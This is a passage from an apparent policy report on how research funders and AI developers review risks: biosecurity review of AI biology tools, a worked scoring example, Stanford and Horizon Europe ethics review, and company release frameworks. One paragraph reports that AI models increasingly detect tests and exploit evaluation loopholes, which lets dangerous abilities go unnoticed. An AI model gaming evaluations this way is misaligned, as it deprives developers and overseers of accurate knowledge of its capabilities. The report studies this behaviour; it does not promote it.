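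Both policies cover AI. UKRI's examples of research with potential misuse risk include unrestricted access to predictive tools that could enable such research, so a developer who plans to publish a model openly may have to justify releasing it as well as training it. UKRI can attach special conditions to an award, and Wellcome's *Responsible conduct of research* warns institutions that Wellcome may audit them and impose sanctions.

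### What the Compact's signatories promise

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, had earlier explored a more uniform approach. NTI's *Standards for Funders and Grantees* describes a proposal for one process, adopted worldwide, that grant applicants would use to assess their own risks. The Compact, which NTI and CEPI launched in June 2024, instead lets each funder design its own process. In NTI's text, signatories make five commitments:

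1. to review biosecurity and biosafety before funding a project;
2. to assess afterwards whether the researchers follow best practices;
3. to write an implementation plan suited to their own mission;
4. to put a named person or team in charge of the reviews;
5. to share best practices with other funders.

None of these commitments obliges a signatory to refuse a project. The text also gives examples of how to fulfil them, which are much more demanding. A funder could compare a proposal with safer alternatives and with not funding it. It could inspect laboratories, or write contracts that let it stop payment after a serious violation. The examples also include reviewing computational research that could become harmful once someone turns the designs into physical organisms.

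One suggestion is that funders share records of projects they have declined. This would weaken the unilateralist's curse, because a funder considering a rejected proposal would know that another reviewer had seen a problem. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* contrasts two funders' decisions on similar proposals from the research organisation EcoHealth Alliance to alter coronaviruses. NIH decided that the work it was considering did not need special review, whereas the US defence research agency DARPA rejected the proposal it received. However, sharing records could also let one funder's mistaken refusal discourage all the others.

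The Compact has no deadline, no outside audit and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. Its examples of enforcement concern grant recipients, not the funders who signed. A funder that breaks its pledge risks only embarrassment, and only if outsiders find out.

In August 2026, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* page still listed only the three original signatories: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund. NTI nevertheless called the Compact "a growing coalition" in *How Funders Can Make Life Science Research Safer and Faster*, published that year.

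NTI reported that the first Bio Funders Forum, in October 2024, drew the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Kavli Foundation, the antibiotics funder CARB-X and PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association. None of them has signed the compact, although Open Philanthropy paid for NTI's work on guidance for funders. NIH, UKRI and Wellcome are also absent from the list of signatories.

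A public agency with binding rules may see little reason to add a pledge. That explanation fits private funders less well, and NTI had identified them as the group that often had few or no safeguards. The Compact has mostly attracted the funders that needed the least persuading, since its three signatories were already interested in preventing pandemics.

### NTI's guidance for reviewing proposals

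In 2025 NTI published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, which sets out a method for carrying out the first commitment. Contributors included Marc Lipsitch, Jassi Pannu and Andrew Hebbeler, CEPI's director of biosecurity. Funders apply the method's three steps only to proposals they have already shortlisted for scientific value. This saves effort, but it also means that reviewers look for dangers in projects their organisation already wants to fund.

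The first step is rapid screening, which should take minutes. The funder checks whether a proposal involves a pathogen known to cause epidemics, a change that could give a biological agent the capacity for large-scale harm, or an agent whose capacity for such harm is unknown. If none of these applies, the proposal needs only the ordinary safety and ethics checks.

The second step is a detailed assessment. To judge how large the harm could be, the funder considers whether the work might, for example, make a pathogen more transmissible or help it resist a vaccine. To judge how likely the harm is, the funder looks at the planned procedures, the laboratory's safety level, the expertise of the safety staff and the institution's record. NTI provides no scores or cut-offs. Research that could cause widespread harm to people should proceed only if it meets four core requirements:

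1. the researchers will work safely, securely and responsibly;
2. they have taken measures to minimise the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards;
3. there is adequate assurance of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to distribute them fairly around the world;
4. no safer research could achieve the same public health ends.

Suppose a group wants to alter a bat virus to learn which mutations would let it infect people. The funder would first ask whether the group could get similar information more safely, for example by comparing existing strains on a computer. It would then ask whether the same money could protect as many people another way, such as by developing a vaccine against that family of viruses. Lipsitch and Galvani proposed this second, broader test in 2014, but neither the 2013 American rules nor the 2026 policy includes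 it.

The third requirement is harder for basic science to meet. A study of how viruses enter cells may eventually lead to many treatments, but researchers can seldom promise one soon. Under the 2015 British statement, new knowledge counted as a benefit, so a funder following that statement and one applying the third requirement could agree about a project's risks and likely findings but reach opposite decisions.

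In the final step, mitigation, funders check that the laboratory meets recognised safety standards and that a qualified biosafety officer has approved the work. They also check for a security plan, a plan for handling sensitive findings before publication, and a procedure for pausing work and notifying the funder after an unexpected result. If an institution lacks money or trained staff, the funder can help with the cost. If the institution cannot reduce a critical risk, the project should not proceed.

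### The missing framework for AI

The screening first sets aside entirely computational projects. NTI tells funders to review these under "existing organizational or external guidelines" because its own guidance for them is still under development. A disclaimer at the end also excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, such as engineered organisms or synthesised sequences. An AI vaccine project therefore falls outside the method whether or not it includes laboratory work.

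NTI promised a separate framework for AI-enabled design, but its guidance still called the framework "forthcoming" in September 2026. The gap resembles the US exemption for purely computational research, although NTI presents it as unfinished work and does not suggest that such projects can skip review.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a related NTI paper that Carter published in January 2026, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts. It recommends managed access, or giving a model only to users whom the developer or host has checked. Riskier tools would need stricter checks, and funders would offer cheap computing infrastructure to developers who followed the procedures. The framework helps a funder decide how a grantee should share a finished model, but not whether to fund its development.

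### CEPI's policy and form

CEPI funds vaccines against epidemic diseases and wants the world to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. It published its first biosecurity policy in early 2026. Shallcross and Hebbeler write in *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* that CEPI wants the benefits of the research it supports to "always outweigh the risks". The policy covers nine areas, including sample storage, synthetic DNA orders, viruses with enhanced epidemic potential, and emerging technologies such as AI.

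CEPI first applied the policy to new grant recipients and planned to add it in mid-2026 to its Third Party Code, the rules for organisations it works with. Recipients report on a checklist whether they comply with each part of the policy, and they can ask for money to fix a weakness. On the checklist, CEPI (2026) tells them to complete the AI form if they are "using or developing AI tools to predict or modify viral sequences".

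CEPI's form, *AI tool risk identification*, is dated February 2, 2026. Its instructions differ from the checklist on which projects must fill it in. They cover projects that develop AI tools, including large language models, biological AI models and agents. A group that develops a model of human antibodies would have to fill in the form under these instructions but not under the checklist. The reverse is true for a group that uses someone else's model to modify a viral sequence. In April 2026, CEPI's page of biosecurity forms still listed the AI template as "in development", so it is unclear how widely CEPI was using it by then.

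### A worked example

Suppose a university group asks CEPI to fund a model that designs vaccine antigens, the parts of a virus that a vaccine presents to the immune system. The group will train the model on protein sequences from the family of viruses that includes measles and Nipah, and publish its weights for anyone to download. The project involves no laboratory work. To design a good antigen, the model must learn which mutations a viral protein can tolerate and which stop antibodies from recognising it. Those predictions could also help someone trying to defeat a vaccine.

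The group first rates how much the model would help an expert cause harm, compared with existing tools, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 4 (a significant increase). A virologist could find promising mutations faster but would still have to make and test a virus, so the group chooses 3.

Next, the group rates how far the model lowers the barrier for someone without expertise, again from 1 to 4. It chooses 2 because a novice would get a list of sequences without the skill to use them. It also chooses 2 for autonomy, because a person selects the target and decides which designs to pursue.

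The group rates benefit against risk on a scale from 1, where benefits greatly outweigh risks, to 5, where risks greatly outweigh benefits. It expects the model to speed up vaccine design and chooses 2, meaning that the benefits moderately outweigh the risks. It must also justify releasing the model openly, and answers that laboratories in poorer countries could then use it without asking permission or paying a fee.

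The group then describes its safeguards. It will leave laboratory measurements of antibody escape out of the training data, run its own tests on the model and hire outsiders to look for ways to misuse it. It cannot offer a dependable filter on requests, because a user who downloads the model can remove the filter.

Finally, the group rates the residual risk from 1 to 5 in each of five categories. It believes that filtering the data will make the model less useful for designing dangerous variants, so it lowers its score for expert misuse from 3 to 2. The table compares the group's ratings with those of an imaginary sceptical reviewer.

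| Residual risk category | Applicant | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work (1 = no, 5 = yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Increased likelihood of harm | 2 | 4 |
| Lower barrier to harm | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit against risk | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Highest score | 2 | 4 |

The reviewer gives less credit for filtering, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing data. The reviewer also thinks a novice could get help from a general-purpose AI agent. NTI observed in spring 2026 that improved coding agents were lowering the barriers to computational biology. Both sets of ratings are defensible, and CEPI's form has no worked examples to help applicants decide between a 2 and a 4.

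### From scores to a decision

Below the five categories, the form has a box for an overall rating, but CEPI gives no rule for calculating it. The rating could be the average or the highest score, for example, but both can mislead. A model that scored 5 for likelihood of harm and 1 in every other category would average 1.8, the same as the applicant's fairly ordinary project. Using the highest score wouldn't hide a serious danger in this way, but it would give every project with laboratory work a 5, even if the researchers only planned to make a harmless protein.

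The laboratory category also distorts the average. If the applicant added a simple laboratory test of its antigens, its average would rise from 1.8 to 2.6, as high as the sceptic's rating of the project without the test. Laboratory work deserves attention because it can create physical hazards, but a yes-or-no answer does not show whether the applicant would be growing a dangerous virus or making a fragment that cannot infect anyone.

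The scales also have different maximums, 4 for the first three questions and 5 for the residual risk categories. An applicant who copies a 4 from the first scale to the second has moved from the highest rating to the second highest without adding a safeguard.

Including benefits in the residual risk creates a different problem, because a more beneficial project gets a lower risk rating even if it is just as likely to cause harm. Anyone who sees only the overall rating cannot tell whether a project is safe or is dangerous but valuable. Those projects need different treatment, since a dangerous but valuable model may justify expensive safeguards. CEPI could avoid this by rating harm first and then weighing it against the benefits.

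CEPI's form has no separate category for open release, although open release largely determines whether CEPI can correct a mistake. Applicants must describe who will have access and justify full openness, but they decide how much this affects the other scores. The form also has no question about whether a safer project could achieve the same result, which is one of NTI's core requirements.

Comparing each new model with existing tools can hide risk that builds up over successive releases. The comparison is sensible, because blocking a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But Yassif, Teran and Palmer, in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, find almost no safeguards on biological AI models, especially openly available protein design tools. Each open release therefore makes the next one look less risky. Ten successive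 models could each score 2 for a minimal increase in risk, yet together increase it greatly.

After reading the form, CEPI chooses one of five outcomes:

1. it needs more information;
2. it rejects the project;
3. it sends the project for further evaluation by CEPI's governance bodies;
4. it agrees in principle but requires extra oversight before funding;
5. it accepts the project with the safeguards described.

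No score leads automatically to any of these. CEPI could accept the vaccine model as proposed if it relied on the applicant's ratings. If it relied on the sceptic's, it could send the project for further evaluation or agree only if the group replaced open release with managed access. That condition would be reasonable here, because the group could still give the model to vaccine laboratories in poorer countries and open it to everyone later, but it could never recall published weights. NTI's slides for the National Academies workshop *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025) describe CEPI as setting up managed access that gives priority to fair access as well as security.

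CEPI has a fair reason for leaving so much to judgement. It notes, when describing the safeguards for its own AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, that there are no established best practices for biosecurity in biological AI tools. A fixed formula could make weak estimates look precise, and applicants would soon learn which answers kept them below the threshold. But CEPI could set a simple trigger without a full formula, such as requiring an outside evaluation for any score of 4 or more for likelihood of harm or lowered barriers.

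### Applicants as their own assessors

Applicants provide all the scores, and the lead researcher signs a statement that they are accurate. This makes sense as a first step because the developers know the model best, but they also want the grant. CEPI's biosecurity and scientific teams both review the answers, and CEPI may require an independent evaluation if a tool's risk is high or uncertain. However, its staff must first recognise the uncertainty from the applicant's own description.

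Funders can give applicants less reason to hide risks. UKRI promises applicants that declaring a misuse risk will not prejudice its decision. CEPI may pay for the extra work needed to reduce a risk, so an applicant who discloses one can get money for safeguards instead of losing the grant. Recipients must also tell CEPI if their assessment changes, and CEPI expects regular updates to every project's risk register. These measures help with risks that applicants know about, but not with the problem in the British system, where an applicant could overlook the danger.

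### Evidence of compliance

CEPI has the best-documented record of the three signatories. CEPI (2025) published an implementation plan, as the third commitment requires, and its policy and forms provide a process for the first two. It also has a dedicated biosecurity team and publishes its forms. The Compact may not have caused much of this, because CEPI set up the team in August 2023, ten months before the Compact launched. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* quotes CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, crediting Canadian government support for the new biosecurity programme.

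The available documents show that funders have review processes, but not whether the reviews change decisions. CEPI's public materials on the AI form do not show how many projects have gone through it, how the scores were distributed or whether CEPI has rejected any. NTI's accounts of the Compact give even less detail about the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. NTI intended the forum for funders to report their progress, and participants described their reviews to one another at the second meeting, in May 2025. But NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* summarises the discussion without naming any project that a funder changed or declined.

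Even basic counts of flagged proposals would help. Wellcome reported three in one period and two in another, which let Rappert ask why there were so few, though the counts did not prove that Wellcome's review worked. Signatories could publish similar counts without revealing sensitive research or embarrassing applicants.

Funders' rules have partly converged anyway, including among organisations that never signed. The table compares four current approaches.

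| | UKRI | Wellcome | NTI guidance | CEPI's AI form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely computational projects | Covered | Covered | Left to each funder | Covered |
| Safer alternatives | Must consider | Must consider | Must rule out | No question |
| Benefits | Must significantly outweigh risks | No stated threshold | Must be substantial, near-term and outweigh risks | Rated, with no cut-off |
| Open release of a model | Possible misuse risk | Covered as a dual-use issue | No AI guidance yet | Needs justification |

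Three of the four approaches cover computational work, and three require applicants or funders to consider safer alternatives. A researcher could reuse much of the same evidence in applications to UKRI, Wellcome and CEPI, but the standards for judging it differ. The invented vaccine model scored 2 for benefit against risk, meaning its benefits moderately outweigh its risks. That meets CEPI's general aim for benefits to outweigh risks, but a UKRI reviewer who accepted the same assessment could refuse the project because its benefits do not significantly outweigh its risks.

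## Ethics review as a condition of AI grants at Stanford and in Horizon Europe

The funders' reviews described so far cover AI only where it involves biology. A system that tutors children, recognises faces or maps land from satellite images can also harm people who took no part in the research. Stanford University and the European Union review such projects too. Stanford makes ethics review a condition of AI grants to its own researchers, and the EU does the same for grants from Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027.

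### What human-subjects boards leave out

American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on people before it starts. They grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. A federal regulation called the Common Rule defines what they review, and it excludes most AI research.

The rule covers only studies about human subjects. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains that boards such as Stanford's therefore decline to review studies of algorithms. Even when people take part, the rule directs boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". For example, one Stanford team proposed a sensor to detect stress at work. A board could check that the volunteers had consented and that their data were secure, but could not consider whether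 employers might later use the sensor to monitor their staff.

The restriction exists because almost any research could harm someone eventually, and a board free to speculate about distant effects could obstruct nearly anything. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* calls the worry about overreach "not unreasonable" but considers it wrong to ignore risks to society altogether. British universities have a similar gap. *Pushing the Limits* (2026), a survey of 24 research-intensive universities, found ethics policies at 22 of them, and most of these policies framed risk around human participants and data. Institutions can choose a wider remit, as Microsoft Research did for its own ethics programme in 2013.

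### How Stanford withholds the money

In 2020 Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs grant competitions for faculty. HAI released grant money only after applicants completed the review. The group tied the review to funding because most AI researchers at Stanford needed no IRB approval but many needed funding.

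Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. In it, they describe the project's main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

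HAI first chooses the proposals it would like to fund on merit and sends only those to the ESR. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, including one who knows the project's field and one who brings a different perspective, for instance from philosophy or anthropology. Each reader rates their concern from 1 to 5. The panel's chairs use the scores to decide which proposals to discuss and which to send back. Applicants see the written comments but not the scores. Those whose proposals are sent back must reply, and the exchange continues until the panel either accepts their plan or advises against funding. HAI makes the final decision.

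The stress-sensor team acknowledged that repressive governments and employers might misuse its device, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team discussed data protection but did not address what would happen once a company sold the sensor. The researchers eventually agreed to explain the importance of their privacy features in every paper from the project, and the panel recommended funding. This safeguard is modest because a company that copies the sensor can ignore the papers.

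### The evaluation of the first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total. It sent back three of the seed proposals more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers who led the 35 seed projects. Researchers from 23 projects replied, and 58% of respondents said that the ESR had influenced their project's design. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be well under half. If the ESR had influenced none of the 12 projects whose researchers did not reply, the share across all 35 would be about 38%. All respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, although 37% of those whose proposals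 had not been sent back would do so only if required.

Interviews with 16 of the researchers tested the review's effect more strictly by asking what had changed. Only four researchers could name a concrete change. One of them was considering redesigning a study of well-being in buildings around how to protect privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their projects later, and five saw no effect. The last said that the panel's points concerned data the team had already collected, so even a review before funding can come too late.

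The evaluation had no control group and no record of what the researchers thought or did beforehand. Some of them might have made the same changes anyway, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which had needed revision. The scheme's founders evaluated their own work, but they had people from outside the ESR and the funding programme conduct the interviews.

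The panel's written comments are better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. This suggests that applicants can miss many risks, yet the British funders' reviews relied heavily on applicants to recognise them. The comments do not show that the Stanford projects became safer. In one case, a team building models to interpret satellite images admitted that authoritarian states could use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had better data. Panelists replied that naming a misuse does nothing to prevent it, but let the project proceed without asking for a response.

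### What has happened to the scheme since

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The panel recorded a risk of bias in 80% of HAI projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%, so misuse is evidently a concern outside biology too.

One of these projects was an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While reading the examples in the ESR's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel asked for more. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR. This led the ESR to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the clearest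 published case of the review changing how researchers dealt with a serious danger, though the account comes from the scheme's own organisers.

The review was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered about 25 awards of up to $75,000 and required a one-page ESR statement. HAI listed the ESR panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria, along with others such as novelty and intellectual merit.

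There is little evidence that others have copied the scheme. Its founders published their materials and reported interest from companies and from other funders at Stanford. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) names Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah as universities with experts who advise researchers on ethics, but a voluntary service does not reach researchers who do not ask for advice. *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing Participatory Science* refers to "some grant-making organizations" with a separate ethics review and gives Stanford's as its example. The Rockefeller Foundation's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers* summarises a Stanford-organised meeting whose participants wanted more institutions to try such arrangements and evaluate them rigorously.

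The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, could make ethics review routine. In 2022 Congress gave it two years to require that proposals address ethical and societal considerations, according to the U.S. Code. Applicants would have to describe any foreseeable risks to society or state that there were none. The deadline passed in August 2024, and NSF was still collecting opinions that autumn, according to Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024).

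Stanford HAI urged NSF to build on the "broader impacts" section of its application form, where researchers already describe how their work could benefit society. In its present form the section is weak, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), because funders' criteria tend to stress public benefit and so give applicants little incentive to mention harm. NSF opened a draft revision of its grant rules for comment until August 2026. FASEB's *Washington Update* describes several changes, including the use of the government's new term "dangerous gain of function", but it is unclear whether the draft carries out the 2022 law.

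### Horizon Europe's appraisal, step by step

Horizon Europe's procedure begins with a table of yes-or-no questions in nine areas, including human participants, personal data, animals, non-EU countries and AI. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a briefing for applicants, explains that anyone who answers yes must add a self-assessment describing the legal and ethical requirements that apply, how the project will meet them and what documents will prove it. The EU regulation requires applicants to address foreseeable issues in the project's "likely impact" as well as in its conduct, so the procedure covers the effects on society that American IRBs must ignore.

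The next step is screening, in which two ethics experts read the shortlisted proposals, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). Proposals that a preliminary check has already cleared skip this step, and those involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells go straight to a full assessment. The experts read the whole proposal as well as the self-assessment, so they can catch issues the applicant overlooked. If they flag an ordinary issue, the researchers usually deal with it themselves under national and European law. The experts can also require an independent ethics adviser or a later check.

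Serious or complex cases go to a full assessment by at least four outside experts, who have four options:

1. clear the proposal;
2. clear it on conditions;
3. ask for more information, if the applicants can easily supply it;
4. send it to a second assessment.

The experts may order a second assessment only if they cannot write suitable conditions for a proposal, and only that assessment can declare the proposal ethically unacceptable. The procedure therefore favours fixing projects over refusing them, as Stanford's does. Refusal is still possible, and BBMRI-ERIC's *Ethics Appraisal Process*, a guide from a European network of biobanks, warns that proposals with unresolved concerns will not receive funding. The conditions that experts set become contractual obligations, and experts can check during the project whether researchers are meeting them.

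It is unclear how many AI proposals the experts flag. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, a large part of the previous EU programme, only a very small share of screened proposals needed further checks once work began. Data protection was among the most common issues.

### The questions on AI and misuse

Horizon Europe's scientific evaluators must say whether a project uses or develops AI. If it does, they judge the AI's technical robustness, which includes resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy and reproducibility (Karatzas, 2022). The ethics experts then take this judgement into account. The arrangement is sensible because an unreliable system can harm people even if its designers meant well, and an ethicist may be unable to tell whether a system is reliable.

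Applicants must also consider whether their system could stigmatise or discriminate against people, and describe what they will do about it at each stage of development. For example, they might test whether the system's decision about a person changes when only that person's sex or ethnicity is changed.

Horizon Europe divides the review of misuse between two groups. Security screeners review research that could help criminals or terrorists, or contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ethics experts review other kinds of misuse, such as surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. In the CEPI example, the main danger of the vaccine-antigen model would go to the security screeners, and the ethics experts might find little to discuss. Stanford's panel discusses both kinds of misuse in one conversation. The European division puts weapons questions before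 specialists, but each group may assume the other has covered a borderline case.

The EU AI Act largely exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so the grant appraisal may be the only European review of such a project's effects on society.

### Who decides, what they weigh and whom they bind

| | Stanford's ESR | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Faculty of the same university | Outside ethics experts |
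| Final decision | HAI | European Commission |
| Benefits | Considered with the risks, no threshold | Scored separately by scientific evaluators |
| Safeguards | Commitments in the applicant's statement | Contractual conditions |
| Partners abroad | Rarely eligible for money | Must meet local law and an EU test |

Stanford's panel considers a project's risks in light of its possible benefits. If no feasible safeguard is sufficient, the panel tells HAI that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The panel has no formula or threshold for this judgment. One medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide whether "the positives outweigh the negatives".

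In Horizon Europe, ethics experts check whether applicants have dealt properly with each ethics issue, while scientific evaluators score the expected benefits. Fernandez-Ranada's outline of the appraisal includes no step at which anyone compares the two. Keeping them separate makes sense for legal rights, because a study's promise should not excuse ignoring consent. It works less well for misuse, where safeguards usually leave some risk and someone has to judge whether the project is worth it. The EU could add a comparison step in the programme that will succeed Horizon Europe in 2028.

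The European rules also apply to foreign partners. Work outside the EU must comply with local law and be legal in at least one member state. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guidance for Canadian researchers, *Ethics and integrity*, all applicants must complete the self-assessment. Canada's federal funders require ethics approval only before they release the money, so a Canadian partner in a European project has to start the ethics work earlier. Eurostars, an international programme for research by small companies, also bases its self-assessment on the Horizon regulation, according to Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026).

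The legality test prevents a European team from going abroad to do something that every member state forbids. But a practice that 26 of the 27 forbid can still pass, so the most permissive country sets the minimum, much as in the unilateralist's curse. As a partial remedy, the experts treat research that appears to exploit weaker standards elsewhere as a serious case and send it to full assessment.

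Stanford has hardly had to align its review with requirements in other countries, because only its own faculty can lead HAI seed projects and the money cannot normally pay outside contractors or partner institutions. Applicants must consider harm to other countries, but the review places no direct obligation on collaborators in those countries.

### Whether the statements become a formality

Critics of ethics statements expect applicants to learn what reviewers want to read and write it without changing their research. One engineer told the ESR's evaluators that the last round of replies felt like "busy work" because the questions were never going to change the research design. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that a panel without enforcement power could become ethics-washing, in which a review makes research look responsible without changing it.

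The best evidence of what researchers do after an ethics review comes from AI conferences, where reviewers can flag a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tracked flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, a leading conference. It found 446 that reappeared elsewhere and compared the versions. In 217, the authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or restricted access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

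Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so their result would understate how effective the reviews were. But some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The result also cannot be applied directly to grants. A conference reviewer sees a finished study and loses all influence over it when the conference rejects it, whereas a funder controls the money and can intervene before the work begins.

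A funder loses much of that leverage once it has paid, however, and researchers may then drop their promises, as the conference authors did. Horizon Europe is better protected because its conditions are contractual and its experts can check whether they are met. The founders of Stanford's ESR planned to ask for an ethics update in each project's annual report. But the 2026 seed grants last only a year, and in its call HAI asks for a final report on findings, impact and publications without mentioning the ESR commitments.

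Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. Funders could similarly ask applicants to disclose earlier refusals. This would provide some of the benefit of the shared records that NTI suggested, without requiring funders to exchange confidential files.

More guidance for applicants could make ethics statements more formulaic. Many of Stanford's researchers wanted examples and lists of common risks, and the organisers supplied a list in the second year. One researcher who wanted more help also warned that statements might become "template-y". *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises formulaic statements and expresses concern that readers would treat its own suggestions as boxes to tick. A panel that reads the whole proposal offers some protection, since Stanford's panelists found risks that applicants had not mentioned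 in about three-quarters of the seed projects. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate harm, notes that funders and their reviewers would also have to learn how to judge statements about societal impact.

A funder could measure the panel's effect by requiring a statement from every applicant but sending only a random half to a panel. A year later, it could ask outsiders who did not know which projects the panel had reviewed to compare the projects' safeguards. Stanford's seed programme makes about 25 awards a year, too few to detect a modest difference quickly. Horizon Europe funds thousands of projects and could run the trial on low-risk proposals within a single year's competitions.

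## AI developers under company frameworks, the EU code and US rules

A company that trains an AI model with its own money needs no funder's approval to begin. Its main risk-benefit review comes later, when it decides whether to release the model, and its own staff do most of it. Laws in the European Union and California make the largest developers document how they decide, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. Of the three, only the EU's law lets a regulator take a model off the market.

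### How a company decides on release

The process starts with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to pose a serious new danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the technical work itself once someone connects it to the right equipment.

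For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids a weakness in CEPI's form, which lets risk build up unnoticed over successive releases.

The company then tests the model. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets new legal requirements. Under this framework, OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out. A weak result can help rule out a dangerous capability, while a strong one leads to further checks, such as trials by human experts. OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

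Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it had concluded Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for automating AI research, but that such conclusions were increasingly hard to reach with confidence and more subjective than it would like.

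If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 plans had four layers: limits on who can use the model, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring of what the model has produced, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the filters. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it requires them during development too.

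The last step is to judge the residual risk. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group does this and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI considers how large and how probable the harm is, leaves a safety margin, and records why it finds the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion. But OpenAI sets no maximum probability of harm in its governance framework, and it relies on "holistic judgment" even to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two careful reviewers could therefore accept the same test results and disagree about release.

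The most serious public test of this system so far came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. The model was rated Critical because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company was already rewriting the framework by August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). New kinds of model may well need new rules, but a developer can change its own rules midway through a review, which an applicant to CEPI or UKRI cannot do.

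### Whether benefits can offset risk

OpenAI does not consider benefits when it assesses residual risk. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, the company must add safeguards before release, however useful the model is. In principle, this sets a fixed limit, like the US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. But OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable, so its staff may tolerate more risk from a valuable model without recording that they did so.

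Anthropic openly counts benefits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". By that standard, Anthropic's own profits would not justify a risk to everyone else. The wording comes from version 3.1, issued in April. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, keeps the same main parts, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

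Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025, Meta considered a model's benefits as well as its risks, but it would not release a model it rated as high risk until safeguards had lowered the rating.

| | Role of benefits | Effect of other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Absent from the test for residual risk | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a risky model |
| Anthropic | Should exceed costs to the world | Some commitments depend on competitors |
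| Meta (2025) | Considered together with risks | Thresholds cover only harm the model would uniquely enable |

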